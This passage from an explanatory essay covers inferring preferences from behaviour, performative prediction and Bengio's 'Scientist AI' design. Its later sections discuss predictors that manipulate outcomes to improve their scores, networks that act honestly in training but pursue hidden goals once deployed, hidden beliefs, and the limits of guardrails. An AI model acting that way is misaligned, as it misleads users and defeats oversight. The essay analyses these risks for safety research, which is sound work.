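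Each proposition can be pictured as an arrow from the origin, with its probability as the horizontal distance and its probability times its desirability as the height. The arrow's slope is then the proposition's desirability. The redescription keeps each arrow's height the same and moves its tip sideways by an amount proportional to that height, which changes the slopes but not their order.

The new beliefs are odd, but the person's ranking of propositions doesn't rule them out. If the person was equally likely to bet on heads or tails, the redescribed person still gives heads a 50% chance overall. But they give it a 75% chance if they bet on heads and a 25% chance if they bet on tails, as though the coin tended to land the way they wanted.

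Uniqueness returns if there is no limit to how good or bad a proposition can be. With *c* = 0.5, a proposition with a desirability of −2 would get a probability of zero, and a worse one would get a negative probability. If desirabilities have no limit in either direction, every nonzero value of *c* gives some proposition a negative probability. Broome admits that it is hard to say in ordinary terms what is special about such preferences.

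A more natural reply seems to be that we can often find out a probability in another way, such as by asking the person what they think of the coin, or by showing them a thousand tosses and assuming they learn from them. One such probability is enough, as long as the proposition is better or worse than the certain one. If we know the person gives winning a probability of 50%, then *c* must be zero and everything else follows.

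Jeffrey and Bolker's result therefore limits what we can learn from a ranking of propositions, but it doesn't prove that the person has no definite opinion about the coin, or that probability and desirability are the same thing. It also doesn't let us derive a goal from probabilities. We can move some of the difference between winning and losing from the desirabilities to the probabilities, but we can't make all the desirabilities equal, because that would represent a person with no preferences.

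### Are people really maximising expected utility?

A representation theorem shows that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility, but it does not show that the agent actually does so. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of a cash machine, which we could represent as a bank clerk with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow keeps his own preferences between acts. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old beliefs and desires.

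Real people don't even meet the theorems' conditions. In one of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, people drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could make this consistent by supposing that they get extra pleasure from a large percentage discount. But if we add a new desire whenever someone's behaviour looks irrational, we can never say that anyone acted against their own wishes, even a dieter who gives in to temptation. To allow for mistakes, we need to know which parts of a person's behaviour express their preferences and which are errors.

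### Armstrong and Mindermann's planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's preferences can't be recovered from its behaviour alone. They divide the explanation of the agent's policy π into a reward function *R*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and bad habits. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

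Suppose a patient has two actions, taking a pill and skipping it, and always takes it in the morning but skips it in the evening. Here are five explanations:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 1 for taking a pill at any time, 0 for skipping | Does what is best in the morning, but always skips in the evening |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Takes the pill in the morning and skips it in the evening, whatever the reward |
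| Perfectly rational | 1 for taking it in the morning or skipping it in the evening, 0 otherwise | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 for taking it in the morning or skipping it in the evening, 0 otherwise | Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Forgetful, reversed | −1 for taking a pill at any time, 0 for skipping | Does what is worst in the morning, but always skips in the evening |

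All five explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, but the right help depends on which one is true. A doctor should send an evening reminder if the patient is forgetful, but not intervene if the patient is perfectly rational. If the last explanation is true, the patient would be better off without the pills.

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the result means that the reward we infer depends entirely on what we assume about the planner, much as the reward implied by a fine-tuned model depended on the reference model. They also apply an earlier result to show how serious this ambiguity could be. Regret is how much worse we do than the best possible policy would. If we know nothing about the planner, then whatever we do on the patient's behalf, our regret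 under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

Watching the patient for longer doesn't help us recover their preferences. If the patient takes the evening pill whenever a reminder sounds, we can account for that by adding a reward for taking pills after reminders. The problem remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

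### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the policy by applying one to the other, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. In the other direction, a few extra lines of code turn the policy into the indifferent, perfectly rational or perfectly perverse explanation. For each of these three,

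$$K(\text{explanation}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where (*p*, *R*) is any pair that fits the policy, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the lengths of the extra code. The three are therefore always about as simple as the simplest explanation there is.

An explanation that people would find sensible is probably longer, because it would have to specify every human bias, including its strength and when it operates. For example, people who have just been reminded of the last digits of their social security number let those digits influence how much they will pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, so the policy alone doesn't settle which biases to list. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. If it is right, a simplicity prior counts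 strongly against the sensible explanation. Such a prior typically halves the probability for each extra bit of program, so a description 100 bits longer starts out about 10<sup>30</sup> times less probable.

Even if the conjecture is wrong, we can't use simplicity to tell a reward function from its opposite. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward adds only a short instruction to the program. The patient who wants to take his pills but forgets in the evening is therefore about as simple to describe as the one who hates taking them and does what he likes least every morning.

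These results depend on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number have short programs. The restriction is fair, and no definition of "reasonable" is generally accepted anyway. Someone who chose a language because it made the sensible explanation short would already have decided which explanation was sensible.

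People nonetheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that people usually want to stay healthy, and another that forgetting is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

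The comparison with Hume is only partly right. What a patient wants seems to be a fact about the patient, even if behaviour doesn't reveal it, and facts about the brain might rule out some planners. We might find, for instance, that the patient has no memory of the evening pill until someone mentions it. But we would still have to decide whether forgetting is a failure to get what the patient wants or a sign of not wanting it very much. We could ask the patient, but an answer is also behaviour, and a perfectly perverse patient would lie. To rely on the answer, we have to assume that people's considered statements are a better guide to their wishes than whether they take the pill.

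### Inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers usually avoid this problem by assuming a planner. In inverse reinforcement learning, they observe an agent's policy and look for a reward function that would explain it. The simplest assumption is that the agent behaves optimally. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000 and worked out which reward functions would make a policy optimal. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result, these are the ones that satisfy

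$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a$$

Here *R* lists the reward for each state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *P*<sub>π</sub> and *P*<sub>*a*</sub> contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The product (*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* is the expected total discounted reward from each state onwards under the policy. The condition therefore means that the agent could never gain by taking a different action for one step and then returning to the policy.

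A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to do anything else. Many other reward functions usually do too. Amin and Singh separate the harmless ambiguities from the important ones. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so they differ only in units. Other reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. A mouse that turns left in a maze with two arms may like what is on the left, or it may dislike both arms but the left one less. An experimenter can find out which by giving the mouse the option to stay where it is.

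Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from state to state needs only a small number of environments to recover an agent's reward function, apart from its zero and unit. The exception is an agent with a constant reward, which might behave in any way. The proof assumes that the agent is optimal in every environment and that the reward depends only on the state. If the reward could also depend on which experiment the agent was in, the agent could have a separate goal for each environment.

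### Rewards that can't be told apart

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out to catalogue the ambiguities that remain even with unlimited data. One of them, potential shaping, was already well known. We assign a number Φ to each state and change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ to

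$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for a clinic and 0 for a patient's home. Going from home to the clinic then adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward, and each further day at the clinic adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If the patient stays there for ever, the discounted sum over those further days is −9, which cancels the initial 9. The additions also sum to zero for any other itinerary starting at home. We therefore can't tell from optimal behaviour whether the patient is indifferent to clinics or enjoys arriving and dislikes staying.

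Different rewards can also lead to the same choices when results are uncertain. Suppose a treatment works half the time. A reward of 2 for a cure and 0 for a failure has the same average as a reward of 1 for either result, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour. But if a better version works 90% of the time, the average is 1.8 under the first reward and still 1 under the second. Someone with an alternative worth 1.5 should then choose the treatment under the first reward and the alternative under the second.

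Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity matters only if it changes the answer to the question we are asking. Any reward that fits a patient's choices may be good enough for copying those choices in the same hospital, but we may need to know more to advise the patient about a new treatment.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

Few people behave optimally, so researchers often assume that an agent makes random mistakes and is less likely to make serious ones. How often the agent chooses each option then indicates how much better one option is than another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for one common model of such agents, observing behavior in two environments or under two discount factors is typically enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives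 the exact condition under which the behavior of two experts with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant.

But human mistakes often follow a pattern. If a patient wants to take her pills but forgets four out of five evening pills, a method that assumes random mistakes will infer that she prefers to skip them, by ln 4, or about 1.4 units of utility. More data will raise the probability the method assigns to this conclusion.

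A wrong assumption can also give a unique answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function but have different discount factors, which the observer doesn't know. In its designed test problems, no reward function fitted unless the discount factors were the true ones. But in a toy problem with just two experts, every pair of discount factors tried had exactly one matching reward function. About 40% of these reward functions gave poor results on new tasks. An observer who assumed the wrong discount factors would therefore have found one reward function that fitted perfectly, with no warning that it was wrong.

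Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that models of human behaviour will always contain some errors of this kind, except perhaps in very narrow settings. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but many people would choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow and yet wait the extra day if both payments were a month away. Researchers have built models that allow for this, and for attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which the wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Better psychology can therefore help, but we would still have to decide whether to count impatience as a preference or a mistake.

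### Learning the cost of errors

Inverse decision theory has the narrower aim of inferring how bad someone considers one kind of error compared with another. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor's treatment threshold depends on how bad they consider a missed heart attack compared with a needless treatment, so if we know each patient's probability of a heart attack, we can infer this comparison from the point where the decision changes. Suppose the doctor treats everyone with a risk of 12% or more and nobody with a risk of 10% or less. The threshold is then between 10% and 12%, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack about 7 to 9 times as bad as a needless treatment.

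This method only works because the doctor is uncertain. If tests always showed who was having a heart attack, every doctor would treat exactly those patients, whatever they thought of the two errors. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then recover the costs. With uncertainty, we can estimate the threshold to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

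decisions, where *p*<sub>*c*</sub> measures how common patients with risks near the threshold are. If risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, we would need 369 decisions to find the threshold to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold were a tenth as common, we would need ten times as many.

We can sometimes recover the doctor's preferences even when the doctor's decisions are imperfect. A busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, and choose the best rule that uses those two measurements. If we know this, we can recover the preferences about as easily as before. If we don't know which measurements the doctor uses, we can still sometimes recover the preferences, with more data and a further technical condition. But if we assume only that the doctor's decisions are *nearly* as good as possible, without saying how they fall short,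 even unlimited data won't determine the preferences.

The method also needs the right probabilities. Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 12% believes that every patient's risk is twice what it really is. The doctor will treat patients whose true risk is 6%, and we will conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack about 16 times as bad as a needless treatment, when the real figure is about 7. Rubin described this ambiguity, in which a mistake about someone's probabilities looks like a difference in their utilities. In this case, we can address it by asking the doctor to estimate each patient's risk before deciding.

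Laidlaw and Russell suggest using the method to check for discrimination. If a doctor has a higher threshold for treating patients without insurance, the doctor is giving less weight to missing their heart attacks, or more weight to treating these patients needlessly. The method would show us that this difference exists, but we would still need to ask whether it is justified.

### Recovering beliefs from known goals

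Conversely, if we know how an agent's decisions are scored, we can work out what those decisions imply about the world. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem of this kind for agents that keep performing well when someone changes their environment.

Levine explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose drug A cures only the first strain of a disease and drug B cures only the second, and the agent scores 1 for each cure. An experimenter sets the probability α that a patient has the first strain, tells the agent, and gradually increases it. If the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.4, the two drugs must have the same expected score there. Writing *x* and *y* for the cure rates that the agent's behaviour implies,

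$$0.4\,x = 0.6\,y$$

so *x* is 1.5 times *y*. The calculation depends on knowing the score. If curing the first strain earned 2 points, the same switch would mean that *x* was only 0.75 times *y*.

The theorem extends this procedure to many variables. For almost all decision problems of a certain type, the best policies under a large enough set of changes determine the exact causal relationships and probabilities among all the variables that affect the score. Slightly worse policies give a slightly inaccurate model. The theorem applies only if the agent's decisions do not affect the variables that the score depends on, which excludes most problems with several steps.

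Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover problems with several steps. Their agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one". Suppose that, for every goal with up to *n* parts, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines the probability *P* of each transition between states with an error of at most

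$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if an agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 parts, we can recover a transition probability of 50% to within 10 percentage points. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered models became more accurate as agents learned to handle longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some of them. But we may learn nothing about the transition probabilities from an agent that only pursues goals one step ahead. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the work to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment.

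Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's theorem, which can assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their theorem recovers facts about the environment, because an agent that was wrong about them would fail at some of its goals. It doesn't show that the agent uses a model of the world to plan, and it doesn't recover the goals, which the experimenters supply. As Levine notes, behaviour alone can't determine both a goal and a model, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

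### Empirical and normative assumptions

Each of these methods needs to know or assume something before it can recover anything else:

| Method | What it recovers | Main assumptions | Can observation check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | Probabilities and utilities | Preferences are coherent, and each outcome is equally good in every state | The first, but bets can't check the second |
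| Optimal behaviour in varied environments | Reward function | The agent is optimal, and its reward depends only on the state | Partly, since some behaviour fits no reward except a constant one |
| Noisy behaviour in two environments | Reward function | We know the form of the noise and the discount factors | Partly, since wrong discount factors sometimes fit no reward |
| Inverse decision theory | Relative cost of two errors | We know the probabilities, and the agent minimises expected loss | Largely, by asking for the probabilities and looking for a consistent threshold |
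| Richens and Everitt's theorem | Causal model | We know the score, and the agent does nearly as well as possible | Yes, by scoring the agent |

If we only want to predict behaviour, these assumptions are empirical, and we can keep whichever ones predict best. We may not care which of several reward functions is the true one. Richens and Everitt's theorem needs no normative assumption, because it requires the agent to get a high score whether or not the agent wants one.

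We make a normative assumption when we use a recovered reward function to help someone. To send the patient an evening reminder, we have to reject the explanation that she is perfectly rational and wants a pill only in the morning. We might reject it by assuming that a pill that works equally well at both times is equally worth taking at both. That is a reasonable view about what is good for patients, but the explanation we rejected predicts her behaviour just as well. Similarly, a hospital might use inverse decision theory to infer that its most experienced doctor considers a missed heart attack eight times as bad as a needless treatment. If the hospital then programs that figure into its software, it is assuming that the doctor is right.

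## Does a system trained only to predict have goals?

When we infer a patient's preferences from what they do, we assume they have some. It is less clear that we can assume this of a predictor, a system trained to output probabilities rather than to choose actions for their effects.

There is a short argument that a system trained only to predict has no goals. The posterior is a function. Given a positive test, it returns 20% for our patient, whether that figure would lead to the patient's survival or death. This function has no aim, so a system that computes it has none either.

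A system can give the same answers as a mathematical function, which has no goals, and still have goals itself. Suppose a hospital clerk works out posteriors by hand and wants the hospital to buy more of a drug that his brother sells. He has this goal even while his sums are correct and his answers match the function's, and one day he might report a wrong probability because of it. Similarly, a neural network might return the right probabilities in every test, and we would still not know what inside the network produces them. To judge whether a trained predictor is likely to have goals, we need to look at what its training rewards.

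### Forecasts that affect the outcome

Suppose a hospital's predictor announces a 50% chance that a patient will recover, and the staff respond with a level of care that makes recovery 50% likely. If it had announced 95%, they would have tried harder and recovery would have been 95% likely. Both forecasts are calibrated, but their expected log losses differ:

$$-0.5\ln 0.5 - 0.5\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69, \qquad -0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.20$$

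Developers who tested several predictors in use and kept the one with the best score would choose the one that announces 95%. That is good for this patient, but the figures would be the same if the event were death. The score favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, so selecting on it could produce a system that acts as if its goal were to make patients predictable, although nobody chose that goal.

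Researchers call such forecasts performative, after the philosophers' term for utterances such as "I apologise", which do something instead of describing it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it stops being the fastest. Their survey distinguishes two properties a model can have. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the data that result from deploying it. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data it brings about, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when we judge every model on its own data:

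$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}\bigl(\theta, D(\theta_{\text{stable}})\bigr), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}\bigl(\theta, D(\theta)\bigr)$$

In general, neither property implies the other. In the hospital, both forecasts are stable, but the 50% forecast isn't optimal.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high figure withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the true probability becomes

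$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Three announcements come true exactly, but a fourth has a lower expected log loss than any of them:

| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | **0.25** |

An AI that chose its announcements to minimise log loss would therefore exaggerate the danger and probably cause a run. If it could make only the three accurate announcements, it would be indifferent between a bank that very probably survives and one that very probably fails.

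When forecasts don't affect outcomes, a strictly proper score gives forecasters the best expected result only if they report their true probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts do affect outcomes, every such score can favor an inaccurate forecast, even if only one forecast would match the probabilities it produces. If the effects are random and vary smoothly with the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

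With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events can choose a score that makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired, but the score must weight accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee any desired level of accuracy in this way. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids the problem in a two-outcome model with audits.

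Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% is then followed by few cases, and a forecast of 50% or less is followed by many. The solution is to make separate forecasts of what will happen with and without distancing.

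Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a forecast did any good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) warns of this problem in medicine. If a hospital withholds treatment from patients with a low predicted chance of survival, their deaths will make the model look accurate. Conversely, some American school districts predict which pupils will fail to graduate so that they can help them, and the more the help works, the less accurate the predictions become.

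### What training on fixed data rewards

Developers usually train predictors on past records, and no forecast can change whether the patients in those records recovered or died. If 95% of similar patients recovered, a forecast of 95% has the lowest expected log loss, so training doesn't push the forecast away from 95%. Now suppose that forecasts make themselves true, so that a forecast of *q* causes a fraction *q* of patients to recover. The expected loss is then −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), and its slope is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*). At 95% the slope is about −2.9, so moving the forecast even closer to certainty would reduce the loss further, a pressure that training on fixed records doesn't create.

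The same is true if developers retrain on new records after each deployment, as long as each round treats its records as given. In the bank example, retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to a forecast of 10%, and starting above 60% leads to 90%. The starting forecast therefore determines whether a run is likely, and training never compares the two results. A run could still be a disaster for the bank's customers, but it wouldn't be evidence that the predictor was aiming at one.

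Oesterheld and colleagues show that training can easily bring back the pressure to account for a forecast's own effects. Some reinforcement learning methods do this by trying out different forecasts and reinforcing those that score well, since a forecast's effects can change its score. A search over training settings does the same if developers judge each setting by the total score its predictor gets in use.

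*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for whether a model prefers predictions that are easy to make true. Experimenters tell the model that they will do whatever it predicts, then ask what experiment they will run next and how it will turn out. They then repeat the question but say that they will ignore the answer. If the model favours simple experiments only when told that they will follow its answer, it may have this preference.

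### Scientist AI

The fullest case that a trained machine can lack goals comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. In a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared the system he wants to build with the laws of physics, which give predictions without preferring any outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument in detail. Its proposed design, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates the posterior probability that a statement in ordinary language is true.

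Much of the text people write is false or self-serving, and a system that learns to imitate it may also learn to imitate the motives behind it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label every item of training data. Direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date. If a drug company announces that its new drug works, the data would contain "the company claimed that the drug works", which is true even if the drug doesn't work.

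During training, the Predictor also has to estimate whether the claim itself is true, as one possible explanation of why the company made it. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that the drug works, and thinks the company would make the announcement with a probability of 90% if it did and 60% if it didn't. The announcement raises the 20% only to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9 + 0.8\times 0.6} \approx 0.27$$

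The 60% reflects the company's wish to sell the drug. The Predictor must account for that wish to interpret the announcement, but it doesn't need to share the wish.

The other main requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in the training process may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. Developers therefore may not choose between versions by their accuracy after deployment. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, since these are questions about cause and effect like any other. Developers may later record those effects and use them as data for a new training run.

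Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. If relabelling possible futures leaves the past, and the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, unchanged, then training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, forecasts influence the direction, and the two directions are mirror images. A predictor that respected this symmetry couldn't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

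But the requirement applies to the training process, and a symmetrical process can have a lopsided result, as when a fair coin lands heads. Training that treats +5 and −5 alike could still produce a predictor that steers towards +5, as long as it was equally likely to produce one that steers towards −5. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a further argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with a dangerous aim by accident.

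### The chance of a dangerous predictor

In the proposed system, a software guardrail around the Predictor checks each answer before releasing it. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor is *dangerous* if, even with the guardrail, using it would raise the risk of that harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues measure this risk by the exact posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal wouldn't count.

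They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands with about the same training loss. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's settings are random, before training. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor} \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

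The bound holds because, within each band, the dangerous fraction starts at no more than *R*<sub>shell</sub> and grows by a factor of at most *C*<sub>bad</sub>. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed *R*<sub>shell</sub> × *C*<sub>bad</sub> either. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If *C*<sub>bad</sub> were a billion, the bound would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

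Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute these two numbers directly in practice, so the theorem is only as reassuring as the estimates of them. They argue that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each user. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

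This is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors would not be independent in the case that worries people. A clerk who wants to sell more of a drug can make thousands of coordinated errors from a single motive. Similarly, if a network contained one goal that affected all its answers about harm, we could infer little from the number of possible errors about how rare such networks are. We would need to know how often networks that predict well also contain such a goal.

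The wider argument for safety rests on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar loss | A single goal could cause many coordinated errors |
| Training doesn't greatly increase their share | Features that help prediction might also make a predictor dangerous |
| Training doesn't reward the consequences of deployment | Developers might keep whichever version performs best in use |
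| The prior and the data are neutral | Someone might select data in order to cause a particular result |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe | Many answers with acceptable risks could add up to serious harm |

Researchers could test the first assumption by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This test could refute the assumption by finding many such networks, but it couldn't prove it. Bengio and colleagues leave other risks out of scope, including mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, malicious queries, and the safety of agents built around the Predictor. They also specify what data labelling must achieve but don't give a finished method.

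### Could good prediction require goals?

Some AI safety researchers argue that prediction itself encourages goal-directed reasoning. To predict difficult things, a system has to choose which evidence to examine and which line of thought to pursue, and training shapes these choices to make its predictions more accurate. If the system could later obtain more computing power or make the world easier to predict, doing so would be a natural extension of what it already does.

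One reply is that a system can choose what to think about without choosing its answer for the effects that answer will have. A chess player can look for good moves without trying to bribe the referee. When the training data are fixed, distorting a forecast to influence someone makes the forecast worse, and training corrects whatever produced the distortion.

However, training can't correct a distortion that never appears during training. A system might predict honestly in training and manipulate people only when it recognised that its answers mattered. Its training loss would be no higher than an honest predictor's, but the same is true of a system that predicts well in training and crashes when deployed, and nobody expects training to produce that. Early versions of a manipulative system would also sometimes mistake training for deployment and give manipulative answers, and training would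 weaken that tendency. It is hard to tell without experiments whether this would remove the goal or only teach the system to hide it better. The orthogonality thesis implies only that a capable system with such a goal is possible, not that training would produce one.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a related worry, that training might produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues its own objective. They answer that an inner optimiser could cause serious harm only by making coordinated errors about safety, and that these errors would raise the training loss if training included enough questions about harm. This answer is strong for errors on questions like those in training, but weaker for a network that could tell real use from training, perhaps from a date in the question, because no training run can cover every question. The argument then again depends on such networks being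 rare.

The network's internal beliefs might also differ from its answers. AI safety researchers call the problem of finding out those beliefs "eliciting latent knowledge". The Scientist AI design includes an Explainer, which proposes reasons in plain language. The Predictor assigns a probability to each reason, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. This would make it harder for the system to give a plausible explanation that played no part in its answer, but Bengio and colleagues accept that beliefs that can't be put into words might stay hidden.

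In his talk, Bengio argued that this would be tolerable because, with enough data and computing power, the system might fail to reveal something it could deduce, but its highly confident answers would be trustworthy. People could then treat every uncertain answer about harm as a reason not to act. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of unobserved statements would drift. For example, "the patient is cured" might come to mean "the patient is recorded as cured", and a confident answer could then be harmful because it answered the wrong question.

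The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different objection. It argues that correlations can't reveal causes without either actions or causal assumptions, so a system that never acts would fall behind one that experiments. A commenter replied that such assumptions can be easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. Records of other people's experiments help too. In the Scientist AI design, people or separate software could also run new experiments and add the results to the data, so the Predictor wouldn't need to choose the experiments itself.

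### Who decides what counts as harm?

Even with a perfect Predictor, people would have to decide which outcomes the guardrail should prevent. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision and don't try to make it. In his talk, Bengio said it should be a social choice, ideally a democratic one.

People must also set the level of risk above which the system withholds an answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing the answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. Most people would agree with that decision, but they might disagree about whether to answer a question with a 1% risk of harm and a large benefit to medicine.

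Choosing the scale on which the guardrail measures risk is also a judgement. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3% adds about 1.12 to the log-odds, and one that raises it from 0.01% to 0.03% adds about 1.10. A threshold of 1 would block both answers and a threshold of 1.5 would allow both, though the first adds a hundred times as much to the probability of harm. The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the safe option. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need separate analysis. A doctor asking about an overdose in the middle of the night would be one such case.

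Someone also has to choose when more than one forecast would make itself true. For the bank, forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally accurate and have the same expected loss. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to the surrounding software, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. This seems right, because a depositor and a speculator betting on the bank's collapse would want different rules.

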